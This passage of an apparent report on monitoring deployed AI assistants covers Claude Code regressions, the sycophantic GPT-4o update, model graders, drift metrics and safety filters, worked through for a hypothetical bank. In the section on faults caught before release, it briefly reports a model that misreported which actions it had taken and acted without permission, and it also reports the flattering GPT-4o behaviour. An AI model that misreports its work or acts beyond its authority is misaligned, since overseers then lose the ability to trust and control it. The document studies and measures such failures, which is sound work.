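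Anthropic promised to develop evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software, run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and build tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy. For the two token bugs, it added a test for unexpected characters and switched to an exact but slightly less efficient method of finding the top candidates.

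### Three changes to Claude Code, March to April 2026

The following spring, the faults were in Claude Code itself. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the product's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking sometimes made the screen appear frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks. The tests had detected the loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it.

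Users soon said Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. In an April forum reply, Boris Cherny (bcherny) of the Claude Code team defended medium effort as a carefully evaluated "sweet spot" for most users. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save customers money when they returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning from the conversation once, but a bug made it do so at every later turn. Claude went on editing files and calling tools with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things and repeat itself. Anthropic believes the bug also explains why some customers reached their usage limits unusually fast, because the shortened history no longer matched the stored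 copy and each request therefore used more of the limit.

That change had passed human and automated code reviews, several layers of software tests and trial use by employees. Two unrelated experiments then made the fault hard to reproduce inside the company, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

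The third change came with a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 16 April. To make the model less wordy, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt and measured the effect of each with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports a Reddit user's claim that the length instructions were still in the prompt afterwards.

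It is hard to say how much worse the product became overall. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites the head of a security firm whose team measured a 47% fall in code quality. That figure combines defects, security problems and task completion, while the 3% figure measures the effect of one prompt change on one evaluation, so the two are not comparable.

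Nolan also reports that Anthropic at first implied that users were largely to blame, and that some customers felt "gaslit". The company denied that it had lacked transparency. It published its full explanation on 23 April, 50 days after the first change.

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt, and to give any change that might reduce intelligence a trial period and a gradual release. These promises address a gap that the 2025 remedies had left. Continuous quality checks on the model servers would not have revealed the caching bug, because the servers were working correctly. To detect it, a probe would have had to open a Claude Code session, leave it idle for over an hour and then continue the task.

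### Days from introduction to repair

| Fault | Introduced | Repaired | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 29 April, when the rollback finished | 5 |
| Misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September, first fix; 16 September, fix complete on Anthropic's and Google's platforms | 30; 42 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 28 August for Opus 4 and 4.1; 2 September for Sonnet 4 | 3; 8 |
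| Wrong candidate tokens | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 | 9–10; 17–18 |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Reasoning cleared at every turn | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Length limits in the prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The repair dates are when the companies say they acted, and some make the repairs look faster or more complete than they were. The five days given for GPT-4o end when OpenAI restored an earlier version that was also too flattering. Anthropic's routing fix had still not fully reached Amazon's platform when the company published its account on 17 September 2025.

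The two slowest repairs were slow for different reasons. Misrouting initially affected so few requests that the complaints looked like noise. The lower effort setting affected most Claude Code users, but Anthropic had chosen it deliberately and took a month to reverse the decision. OpenAI moved faster partly because the problem reached all its users at once and it had an earlier version ready to restore. The length limits lasted only four days, but by then Anthropic's engineers were already looking for causes of poor performance.

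### What would have caught the faults sooner

Better tests would have helped most with sycophancy and the length limits. A sycophancy test was feasible well before April 2025, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The broader evaluations that exposed the 3% drop could have run before 16 April. The case for better tests is weaker for the caching bug, because someone would have had to think of testing a session that had been idle for an hour. When Anthropic later gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code and the related repositories to review, the model found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. But Opus 4.7 came out six days after the fix, so most developers could not have run this check at the time.

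Monitoring was the best remedy for the misrouting, and a simple count of short requests arriving at the long-context servers would have been enough. That count should have stayed near zero, and its rise on 5 August would have been visible without anyone grading answers. A count of Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts might have revealed the corrupted output within hours. The wrong-candidate bug would have been harder to catch because it depended on batch size. A test would have had to run under realistic load and compare the approximate method's choices with those of the exact method.

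Live measurement failed in the GPT-4o episode because it measured the wrong thing. OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings as part of both the model's training and its evaluation, so the A/B test was not an independent check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that trial users were also more likely to return each day. A larger or longer trial would probably have made the company more confident in the wrong decision. The tone team's complaint was better evidence, although it was not quantified.

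Looking into user reports sooner would have shortened the effort episode most, because users identified the problem soon after the change and restoring a setting fixed it. It might also have started the 2025 investigation a couple of weeks earlier. But Willison remarks that complaints about a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded.

Complaints about OpenAI's coding product, Codex, increased around the launch of a new model in September 2025, while the main product metrics and the team's own use showed nothing wrong. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team assigned engineers full-time to investigate, removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off) and began handling over 100 reports a day. The team found slightly worse results on some older hardware, which it removed, and a bug in under 0.25% of sessions that could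 make the model switch languages mid-sentence, but no single large fault. A growing share of sessions also used a feature that summarises the conversation when the context window is nearly full, and the team's evaluations showed that results got worse as the number of summaries in a session rose. The complaints therefore reflected both small faults and changes in how people used the product.

Those reports were useful because engineers could trace them. An upgraded feedback command let the Codex team follow a reported conversation through the system to the machine that had processed it. Cherny did something similar in the discussion thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks*. After reading five transcripts that a user had submitted, he checked the telemetry and found that every request had used high effort, which ruled out the lower default as the cause. Claude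 had produced no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, and he suspected the feature that lets the model decide how long to think. That feature is not among the three causes in Anthropic's later account, which may therefore be incomplete.

Customers can analyse their own records, but they see only part of the system. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files found that the model had shifted from researching first towards editing first. The symptoms she reported closely matched the causes Anthropic identified, though Anthropic did not confirm every claim. In the April reply, bcherny warned that one user analysis had probably misjudged the amount of reasoning, because a recent display change had left reasoning out of locally stored transcripts.

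### Faults that leave no postmortem

All seven faults are known because they got past the tests and people noticed them, so they can't show how often tests catch faulty updates. If a company's tests stopped 95 of 100 faulty updates, outsiders would hear of at most the five that the tests missed.

Faults caught before release occasionally become public. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken and would proceed without asking permission. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also reports the decision. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to treat behaviour problems of this kind as reasons to block a launch, and the cancellation is some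 evidence that it now does. The cancellation made news because it involved a flagship model, whereas a prompt edit dropped after failing an evaluation would attract no attention.

The record also omits faults that nobody recognises. Programmers are unusually good at spotting a decline, because broken code fails visibly and they keep their transcripts. A customer who receives a slightly worse explanation of a bank's refund rules has nothing to compare it with. Outside trackers fill some of the gap. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes one that runs 50 coding tasks a day through Claude Code, although that sample is too small to distinguish a 3% drop from daily variation.

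The bank can avoid this bias in its own records by logging every fault it finds and the check that found it, including faults that never reach a customer. After a year, it could calculate what share of its known faults the release tests caught, a figure that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives in these accounts.

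## Model health metrics: service, answer quality and drift

In the episodes that OpenAI and Anthropic described, the products mostly kept running while their answers got worse. The bank therefore needs separate measurements of whether its assistant is running, whether its answers are good and whether its work has changed. Servers automatically record the data that show whether the assistant is running. Measuring quality requires judging what a correct answer would have been, and detecting a change in the work requires comparing it with an earlier period. If the bank combined all three measurements in one health score, fast servers could offset wrong answers.

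### Whether the service is running

The table gives invented values for five service metrics and one quality metric for the bank on two Tuesdays. Between those dates, a faulty update to the document store brought back last year's refund rules.

| Metric | Definition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Requests answered within 30 seconds ÷ all requests | 99.92% | 99.93% |
| Error rate | Requests that end in an error message ÷ all requests | 0.05% | 0.05% |
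| Tail latency | Time within which 99% of requests finish | 9.0 s | 8.6 s |
| Cost per completed task | Computing cost ÷ tasks completed | $0.30 | $0.28 |
| Tool-call failure | Failed tool calls ÷ all tool calls | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Acceptable answers | Acceptable answers ÷ answers reviewed, in a random sample | 97% | 91% |

On the first Tuesday, 800 of the million requests got no timely answer; 500 ended in an error message and 300 timed out. The bank should count both kinds of failure in the customer's app, because the server has no record of requests that never reach it.

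Tail latency matters because an average can hide long waits. If a system handles a million requests a day and its 99th-percentile latency is nine seconds, 10,000 requests a day still take longer than that. Delays are more common when requests involve many steps. If each of nine steps is slow 1% of the time, independently of the others, 8.6% of requests will include at least one slow step.

For tool calls, the bank should measure the failure rate on first attempts, because software that automatically retries a failed call once can make a 10% failure rate look like 1%.

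Cost per completed task is more informative than cost per request, which makes an assistant look cheap even if customers have to ask ten times. But the $0.30 per completed task covers only computing. Rao and colleagues list indirect costs, such as human labour, among the gaps in current monitoring. Suppose customers complete their tasks in 80,000 of the day's 100,000 conversations, and the assistant passes another 5,000 conversations to staff at $6 each. The staff cost adds $30,000 a day and raises the cost per completed task from $0.30 to about $0.68.

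The service metrics looked normal on the second Tuesday because every component worked. The retrieval software fetched a document, the model followed it, and the assistant told customers that the refund window was 60 days when it was now 90. Refusing a refund takes fewer steps than paying one, so latency and cost improved slightly. The software recorded the conversations as complete. Only the reviewers, who knew the current rules, could see that the answers were wrong.

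### Five ways to measure answer quality

| Method | Delay | Main bias | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production probes | Minutes | Cover only a few fixed questions | Very low |
| Real outcomes | Days to months | Missing for customers who give up | Low to collect, but hard to link to answers |
| User corrections | Minutes to days | Overrepresent unhappy customers | Very low |
| Human review | Hours to days | Depends on who reviews and how strictly | About two minutes of staff time per answer |
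| Model grading | Seconds to hours | The grader's own leniency, strictness and blind spots | Up to about a cent per answer |

A good production probe has an answer that software can check without judging the wording. The bank could ask for the balance of a test account that holds exactly $412.07. Another probe could request a refund from a merchant account the bank owns, which would test the whole nine-step path without paying an outsider. The bank should change the amounts regularly so that a stored reply can't pass, and leave probe traffic out of its customer statistics. It also has to update the expected answers when a policy changes, or correct replies will start to fail.

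Each probe should open a new conversation, because a probe that continues one long conversation could stay on a healthy server indefinitely. If 0.8% of new conversations reach a faulty server, as in the early stage of Anthropic's routing bug, 288 probes a day have about a 90% chance of reaching it at least once. A probe that reaches the faulty server may still get the right answer.

Real outcomes are better evidence but arrive late. The bank may learn whether a refund was justified only when the merchant responds weeks later. Medicine has the same problem. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers commonly substitute billing codes for clinical outcomes, or readmission within 30 days for readmission within 90. The bank could similarly count customers who return within a week about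 the same charge. Such substitutes can become less reliable over time. If an app redesign hides the contact button, repeat contacts will fall even though the answers are no better.

Outcome data are also incomplete. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a pilot in a Vietnamese intensive care unit, where a model read patients' pulse waveforms and notified clinicians when it predicted that tetanus was getting worse. The software made a record when the predicted probability passed 50%. The team sorted clinicians' feedback into four categories: true progression, unexplained alert, recovery phase and hospital-acquired infection. These categories help engineers find causes, such as too few waveforms from recovering patients in the training data. But records that begin with an alert provide no feedback on patients who got worse without one. The bank similarly gets no feedback from customers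 who accept a wrongful refusal and never call again.

User feedback, such as a thumbs-down or "that's not what I asked", is fast and inexpensive to collect, but it comes from an unrepresentative group of users. A participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer only when unhappy. Suppose 3% of the bank's one million answers are bad, and 10% of customers who get a bad answer press thumbs-down, while 1% of the rest press thumbs-up. The bank would receive 3,000 negative ratings and 9,700 positive ones, so 24% of its ratings would be negative. The trend in that percentage could still be useful if the two response rates stay the same.

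Human review of a random sample avoids that problem, but reviewers disagree. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues report that two physicians rating the same material commonly diverge by 30–40% or more. A bank's refund rules are probably clearer than most medical questions, though the question of whether an explanation was helpful may not be. The bank should have two people independently grade some of the same answers, because it can't interpret a small change in the quality figure without knowing how much reviewers differ.

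### How well model graders agree with people

A model grader is a language model that receives a question, an answer and a set of criteria, and returns a verdict. Researchers call the method LLM-as-a-judge. The simplest measure of its accuracy is raw agreement, the share of verdicts that match a human reviewer's, but this is misleading when one verdict is much more common. If reviewers accept 97% of the bank's answers, a grader that accepts everything will agree with them 97% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

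κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect. For the grader that accepts everything, *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are both 0.97, so kappa is 0.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used model graders. Agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96% in the 13 studies whose rates were compared, with a median of 83%. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 across 10 studies, with a median of 0.78. These results are respectable but depend heavily on the comparison. One grader matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Another, Claude Opus 4.6, had a kappa of 0.78 when checking medical concepts but 0.24 when the researchers had altered the concepts.

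The largest test so far, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), is less encouraging. It collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of 2,391 pairs of answers with expert preferences, a grader with 85% raw agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. With three equally common verdicts (first answer better, second answer better, tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The 85% excludes pairs that the human called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them. Ties therefore probably account for much of the gap, which suggests that graders are weakest on close calls.

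On JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct answers, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B placed fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so the bank shouldn't choose a grader from a single public ranking. It needs to compare candidate graders with its own reviewers on its customers' questions.

A consistent grader can still be wrong. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated the test, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased grader. This bias affects comparisons between two answers, such as those from the old and new versions in a canary release. The bank can cancel it by presenting each pair in both orders. The belief that graders prefer long answers may be out of date, since none of the 21 models showed more than a tiny correlation between length and verdict on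 MT-Bench.

When a grader scores one answer at a time, the main concern is whether it is too lenient or too strict. *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses Brazilian university entrance exams, found that its grader was lenient and mostly erred by accepting points that two human reviewers rejected. The grader's kappa with the reviewers was 0.69 and 0.64, compared with 0.82 between the reviewers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the grader agreed with people on 88.3% of answers to legal questions, wrongly failed 10.8% and wrongly passed 0.9%. It was strict, often failing answers that were correct but not specific enough.

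The bank can correct for such errors if it measures them. The legal grader passed 85% of the answers that people considered correct and 3.2% of those they considered incorrect. If 97% of the bank's answers are acceptable, a grader with the same error rates would pass only 82.5%, and 83% of the answers it failed would actually be fine. To recover the true share:

true share = (share passed − 0.032) / (0.85 − 0.032) = (0.825 − 0.032) / 0.818 ≈ 0.97

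If the true share fell to 96%, the grader would pass 81.7%. The pass rate is far below the true share, but it still shows the trend as long as the grader's error rates stay the same.

A grading model rented from a supplier can change without notice, just as the assistant can, which is why Norman and colleagues describe their own results as a snapshot. To detect such changes, the bank can have the model regrade a fixed set of, say, 300 answers that people have already reviewed each day and check whether the scores move.

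A grader's error rates may also depend on who wrote the answer. *BenGER* (2026) tested a GPT-5.4-mini grader on solutions to German legal problems. Its pass/fail verdicts had a kappa of 0.60 with human reviewers, and its average score was almost identical to theirs. The researchers also tested whether it could replace a reviewer, using one expert's grades as the reference. It passed this test for solutions written by people but failed it for those written by models. The result is tentative because there were only five reviewers, but it is a concern for the bank, whose assistant writes every answer that the grader would score.

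Using several model graders helps less than one might expect, because they can agree on answers that divide human experts. On Thai bar-exam essays, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found that three models agreed with each other more closely (average kappa 0.71) than three human examiners did (0.47). The difference came from 3 of the 15 answers, which concerned a point the regulations did not cover. The examiners' disagreement revealed a real ambiguity that the models' agreement would have hidden. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend using a grader from a different model family than the system it grades, partly because models tend to prefer their own output.

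Graders remain attractive because they are cheap. The models that Norman and colleagues tested cost $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens. If each verdict takes 2,000 tokens, grading 1,000 answers costs $0.30 to $10, compared with 33 hours of staff time, and grading all million answers costs $300 to $10,000 a day. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues suggest letting automated checks clear low-risk answers and send doubtful ones to experts. The experts should also see a random sample of the cleared answers, since otherwise nobody would discover what the grader misses.

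### Three kinds of drift

Drift metrics compare the assistant's current work with a baseline. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) uses *X* for the inputs, *Ŷ* for the system's outputs and *Y* for the correct answers.

| What changes | Notation | Example at the bank | Ground truth needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | P(*X*) | Disputed charges grow from 20% to 30% of requests | No |
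| Outputs | P(*Ŷ*) | The assistant approves 75% of refund claims instead of 60% | No |
| Relation between inputs and correct answers | P(*Y* given *X*) | A new law entitles customers to refunds that the old rules excluded | Yes |

Researchers usually call the first row covariate shift, data drift or feature drift, and the last row concept drift. They use different names for the middle row, a change in the system's outputs. Leest and colleagues call it prediction drift, while Naveed and colleagues call it label drift. The latter is easy to confuse with "label shift", which Dolin and colleagues use for a change in how common each true outcome is, such as a rise in flu cases in winter. The difference matters because outputs should change when true outcomes do. If more customers now deserve refunds, the assistant should approve more refunds. If approvals rise while the claims are no stronger,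 the assistant has become too generous, or someone has found a way to manipulate it.

The bank can track many outputs without knowing the correct answers, including approval rates, reply lengths, languages and how often the assistant hands a customer to staff. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) also suggests tracking measures of the model's confidence. A change in outputs doesn't necessarily mean they have become worse. The paper cites an early study in which GPT-4 gave different answers to 25.5% of radiology exam questions when researchers repeated them several months later. That difference can't be attributed to drift without knowing how many answers GPT-4 would have changed if asked again the same afternoon.

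### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) summarises how far a set of shares has moved from its baseline:

PSI = Σ (current share − baseline share) × ln(current share / baseline share)

Suppose the bank sorts requests into three topics and compares this week with the week of its release test.

| Topic | Baseline | Current | Difference | ln(current / baseline) | Product |
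|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balances and payments | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Cards | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disputed charges | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.063** |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no product is negative and a fall in one topic can't cancel a rise in another. By convention, analysts treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate change and anything higher as a large one. Here the index stays below the warning threshold even though requests about disputed charges have grown by half, from 200,000 a day to 300,000.

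That growth could produce many more bad answers even if the assistant remains exactly as good at each topic as before. Suppose it gets 1% of balance questions wrong, 2% of card questions and 8% of disputes. Its overall error rate would rise from 2.7% at the baseline shares to 3.4% at the current shares, or 7,000 more bad answers every day.

The index is even less sensitive to rare topics. If requests to change a payee's bank details, a common element of fraud, rose from 0.1% of traffic to 1%, they would add only about 0.02 to the index. A new topic has a baseline share of zero, so the formula divides by zero unless the analyst substitutes a small number, and the result then depends on which number. The index also misses any change within a topic. The bank should therefore plot the share of each important topic alongside the index, and choose warning limits from its own history instead of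 relying on 0.1.

### Drift without harm and harm without drift

Leest and colleagues give an example of an ambiguous drift alert. A shopping site has a model that predicts which customers will leave, and page visits by younger users suddenly drop. The site's own marketing campaign for older shoppers might have caused the drop, which would be harmless and temporary. A competitor's sale might have changed how younger people shop, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a change in the data format might have corrupted the records, in which case engineers should repair the data pipeline and leave the model alone. The drop looks the same in all three cases, so an engineer has to check campaign dates, error logs and how recently the data was updated to tell them apart.

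The bank's storm-delayed travellers would trigger a similar alert, because disputes about one airline might triple while the assistant still handled every one correctly.

The reverse happened with the stale refund rules. Customers asked the same questions in the same proportions on both Tuesdays, so the PSI for topics would have been close to zero even as the share of acceptable answers fell from 97% to 91%. An output metric such as the refund approval rate might have changed, but only if it was measured separately for the affected claims. Concept drift is similarly hard to detect because it can occur without a change in the inputs or outputs.

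Naveed and colleagues note that teams use drift as a stand-in for performance when they lack ground truth. The bank should treat a drift alert as a reason to review more answers, but it should never take a lack of alerts as evidence that the answers are good.

### Separate tests for data change and performance loss

Dolin and colleagues argue for testing the two things separately, with explicit limits on how often each test gives a wrong result. A test for data change starts from the hypothesis that the data before and after release come from the same distribution:

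*H*₀: *p*₀ = *p*₁

A test for performance loss starts from the hypothesis that any decline is within a tolerance τ, which the organisation chooses in advance:

*H*₀: *M*₀ − *M*₁ ≤ τ

*M* can be any performance score, such as the share of acceptable answers. With a baseline of 97% and a tolerance of one percentage point, the bank would act only on strong evidence that the true share had fallen below 96%. Without the tolerance, a test with a million requests a day would almost always find some difference.

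They also describe a test against a fixed minimum, which catches gradual declines that a comparison with a baseline can miss. If the bank resets its baseline every quarter and quality falls 0.8 points each time, no quarterly drop exceeds the one-point tolerance, but after a year the share is down to 93.8%. A fixed minimum of 95% would expose the decline in the third quarter.

An average can also stay steady while one group of customers gets worse service. The paper proposes marking each prediction as correct or incorrect and testing whether the pattern of errors across inputs has changed. If errors fell on card questions and rose on joint-account questions, the bank's overall figure might stay at 97%, but this test could detect the shift.

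The main weakness of their scheme is that it tests performance only after a significant change in the data. A team without ground truth can test only for changes in the inputs, so it would never test performance in a case like the stale refund rules. The bank should review a random sample of answers every day, whether or not anything has drifted. It would also have to adapt the method, because Dolin and colleagues deal only with predictive models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk, and explicitly exclude language models.

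They consider having the model learn continuously from new data instead, which would let it adapt as soon as conditions change. They reject this for medicine because it requires frequent ground truth and because a model that keeps changing is hard to audit. The same objections apply to a bank.

### Evidence from medical AI

Medicine provides some of the best long-term evidence on drift, because hospitals eventually learn what happened to many of their patients. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven models that predicted acute kidney injury. The models still ranked patients well by risk, but their calibration got worse, meaning that the predicted probabilities no longer matched how often the injury occurred. A team that tracked only the ranking would have missed this, and doctors who acted whenever the predicted risk passed 20% would have treated too many or too few patients.

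Some models decline slowly. Guan and colleagues also cite a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland between 2016 and 2018, in which models that predicted deaths in hospital gradually got worse but remained effective for more than a year after training. A COVID-19 diagnostic tool also held up fairly well in the field. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, its AUC averaged about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use and varied between 0.66 and 0.74. (AUC is the chance that the tool scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it.) Without the number of patients in each period, we can't tell how much of that variation was chance. The same review describes a voice-based monitoring system that completed 94% of questions about daily activities but fewer than 10% of those about treatment, a gap that an overall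 completion rate would have hidden.

Despite this experience, plans for monitoring appear to be uncommon. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found a post-deployment surveillance plan for only 9% of AI-based tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The review counted only prospective studies for surveillance after release that were included in public approval documents, and found them in 62 of 692 documents dating from 1995 to 2023. Some manufacturers may have had plans that weren't in those documents. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 16.7% of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 reported a predetermined change control plan, which sets out in advance how the manufacturer may modify the device. That isn't a surveillance plan, so the two percentages don't show a trend.

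In a 2024 national sample of hospitals, 58.1% monitored their AI tools after introducing them, but most of those hospitals had no continuous drift detection.

Evidence about real outcomes is much rarer. A study published in August 2026 found that developers had tested only three of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices for their effect on patients' health before clearance, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. Reports of harm after release are an incomplete substitute. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for 5.2% of devices cleared up to July 2023 and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than the rates for comparable devices without AI. The AI devices may be safer, but a missed diagnosis is counted only if someone discovers it, connects it with the software and files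 a report.

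## Safety metrics: harmful answers, refusals and unauthorised actions

Harmful answers are usually much rarer than wrong ones, which makes them harder to count. By reviewing 1,000 answers a day, the bank could see its share of acceptable answers fall from 97% to 91%. But if 12 answers in a million are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of containing one. The bank therefore needs automated filters to search all its traffic, and errors by these filters cause most of the difficulty in measuring safety.

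### Six rates and their denominators

The values below are invented, for a day with a million requests and 1.5 million tool calls.

| Metric | Definition | One day at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-output rate | Harmful answers delivered ÷ all answers delivered | 12 per million |
| Wrongful-refusal rate | Legitimate requests refused ÷ all legitimate requests | 0.8% |
| Filter trigger rate | Requests the filter flags ÷ requests the filter scores | 0.51% |
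| Attempted unauthorised actions | Tool calls beyond the assistant's authority ÷ all tool calls | 60, or 40 per million |
| Completed unauthorised actions | Such calls that take effect ÷ all tool calls | 3, or 2 per million |
| Monitoring coverage | Tool calls that a monitor examines ÷ all tool calls | 94% |

The bank first has to define what it considers harmful, such as answers that assist fraud, reveal another person's data or push a customer towards serious financial loss. Suppose the assistant gives 12 harmful answers in a day, eight in response to 100 harmful requests and four in response to innocent questions. Its failure rate on harmful requests is then 8%. If fraudsters send twice as many requests the next day, the harmful-output rate will rise, but the failure rate need not change. The harmful-output rate measures how much harm reaches people, while the failure rate measures how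 well the assistant resists harmful requests.

A refusal here means declining to help at all, so correctly turning down a refund claim doesn't count. On this day the assistant refuses 92 harmful requests and about 8,000 legitimate ones. This means 99% of its refusals are wrongful, even though it refuses fewer than 1% of legitimate requests. Reporting only one of these percentages would mislead some readers.

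An action can be unauthorised even if the bank's software permits it (the next section covers permissions). If policy caps refunds at $200 but someone has set the software's limit to $500 by mistake, a $350 refund is unauthorised but goes through without an error. The refund service logs the attempts it blocks, but the bank must compare payments with its written policy to find unauthorised refunds that went through. It should also count the conversations with at least one unauthorised attempt, because an agent that retries each time it is blocked can produce dozens of attempts from one request.

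### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose the filter screens all one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 95% of the harmful requests (its sensitivity) and doesn't flag 99.5% of the harmless ones (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 5,000 | 994,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 5,095 | 994,905 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,095 flags, or 1.9%, are correct. The filter is accurate by ordinary standards, but there are about 10,000 harmless requests for every harmful one, so even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces far more false flags than correct ones (the base-rate problem). If the bank blocked every flagged request automatically, it would turn away about 5,000 legitimate customers a day to stop 95 harmful requests. Having people review every flag, at two minutes each, would take 170 hours a day.

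A second filter can reduce the number of flags. If it keeps 95% of the correct flags and 2% of the wrong ones, about 190 remain, and nearly half are correct. This assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes. If the same odd phrasing causes errors in both, the second helps less.

The bank might hope to estimate the number of harmful requests from the flags alone. The flagged share is a mixture of correct and wrong flags:

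flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the bank's numbers:

(0.0050945 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.0001, or 100 requests in a million

This is the correction that the bank used earlier for a strict model grader. It worked there because acceptable answers were common. Here it fails if the bank is even slightly wrong about its filter. If the bank believes that specificity is 99.4% when it is really 99.5%, the formula gives:

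(0.0050945 + 0.994 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.994 − 1) ≈ −0.00096

This gives an estimate of minus 959 harmful requests a day. An error of the same size in the other direction gives about 1,160, which is more dangerous because it looks plausible. To estimate specificity with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, the bank would need to test the filter on about 500,000 messages that people had confirmed as harmless. Even then, the estimate of 100 harmful requests a day would have a standard error of about 106.

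Reviewing a random sample of the flags works better, because it doesn't require knowing the specificity. Among 500 flags, reviewers would find about nine real cases, which implies about 95 among all 5,095, with a standard error of about 31. Reviewing the sample takes 17 hours. The estimate covers only the harmful requests that the filter caught.

### Auditing what the filter missed

Reviewers have to read unflagged requests to find the rest. A plain random sample is nearly useless for this because only five of the 994,905 unflagged requests are harmful. A sample of 1,000 has a 0.5% chance of including one. Even if the sample contains no harmful requests, by the rule of three there could still be about 3,000 missed requests a day.

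Most filters score each message and flag those above a threshold, so the bank can concentrate on messages that fell just short. Suppose four of the five harmful requests missed each day are among that day's 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged messages. Reviewing 1,000 of those messages every day would find about six harmful requests in a month, compared with a 14% chance of finding even one through purely random samples. Because reviewers see one in 20 of these messages, each harmful request they find represents about 20. The bank still needs some purely random review, since a message in a language the filter handles badly may get a very low score. It can also measure the filter's sensitivity directly by sending known harmful messages from test accounts, though only for kinds of harm that someone has already thought of.

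A total count of harmful answers doesn't show how serious they are. The bank could weight each case by severity, giving 1 to a mild case, 20 to a serious one and 500 to a severe one, such as revealing another customer's account history.

| | Mild | Serious | Severe | Count | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 80 | 4 | 0 | 84 | 160 |
| Second week | 40 | 3 | 1 | 44 | 600 |

The count nearly halves while the weighted score almost quadruples. But this result depends on the weights, which are a judgement. If a severe case counted for 50, the second week's score would be 150 and the bank would appear to have improved. The bank should set the weights before seeing the results, show the count at each level, and investigate each severe case whatever the total.

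### When filter triggers fall

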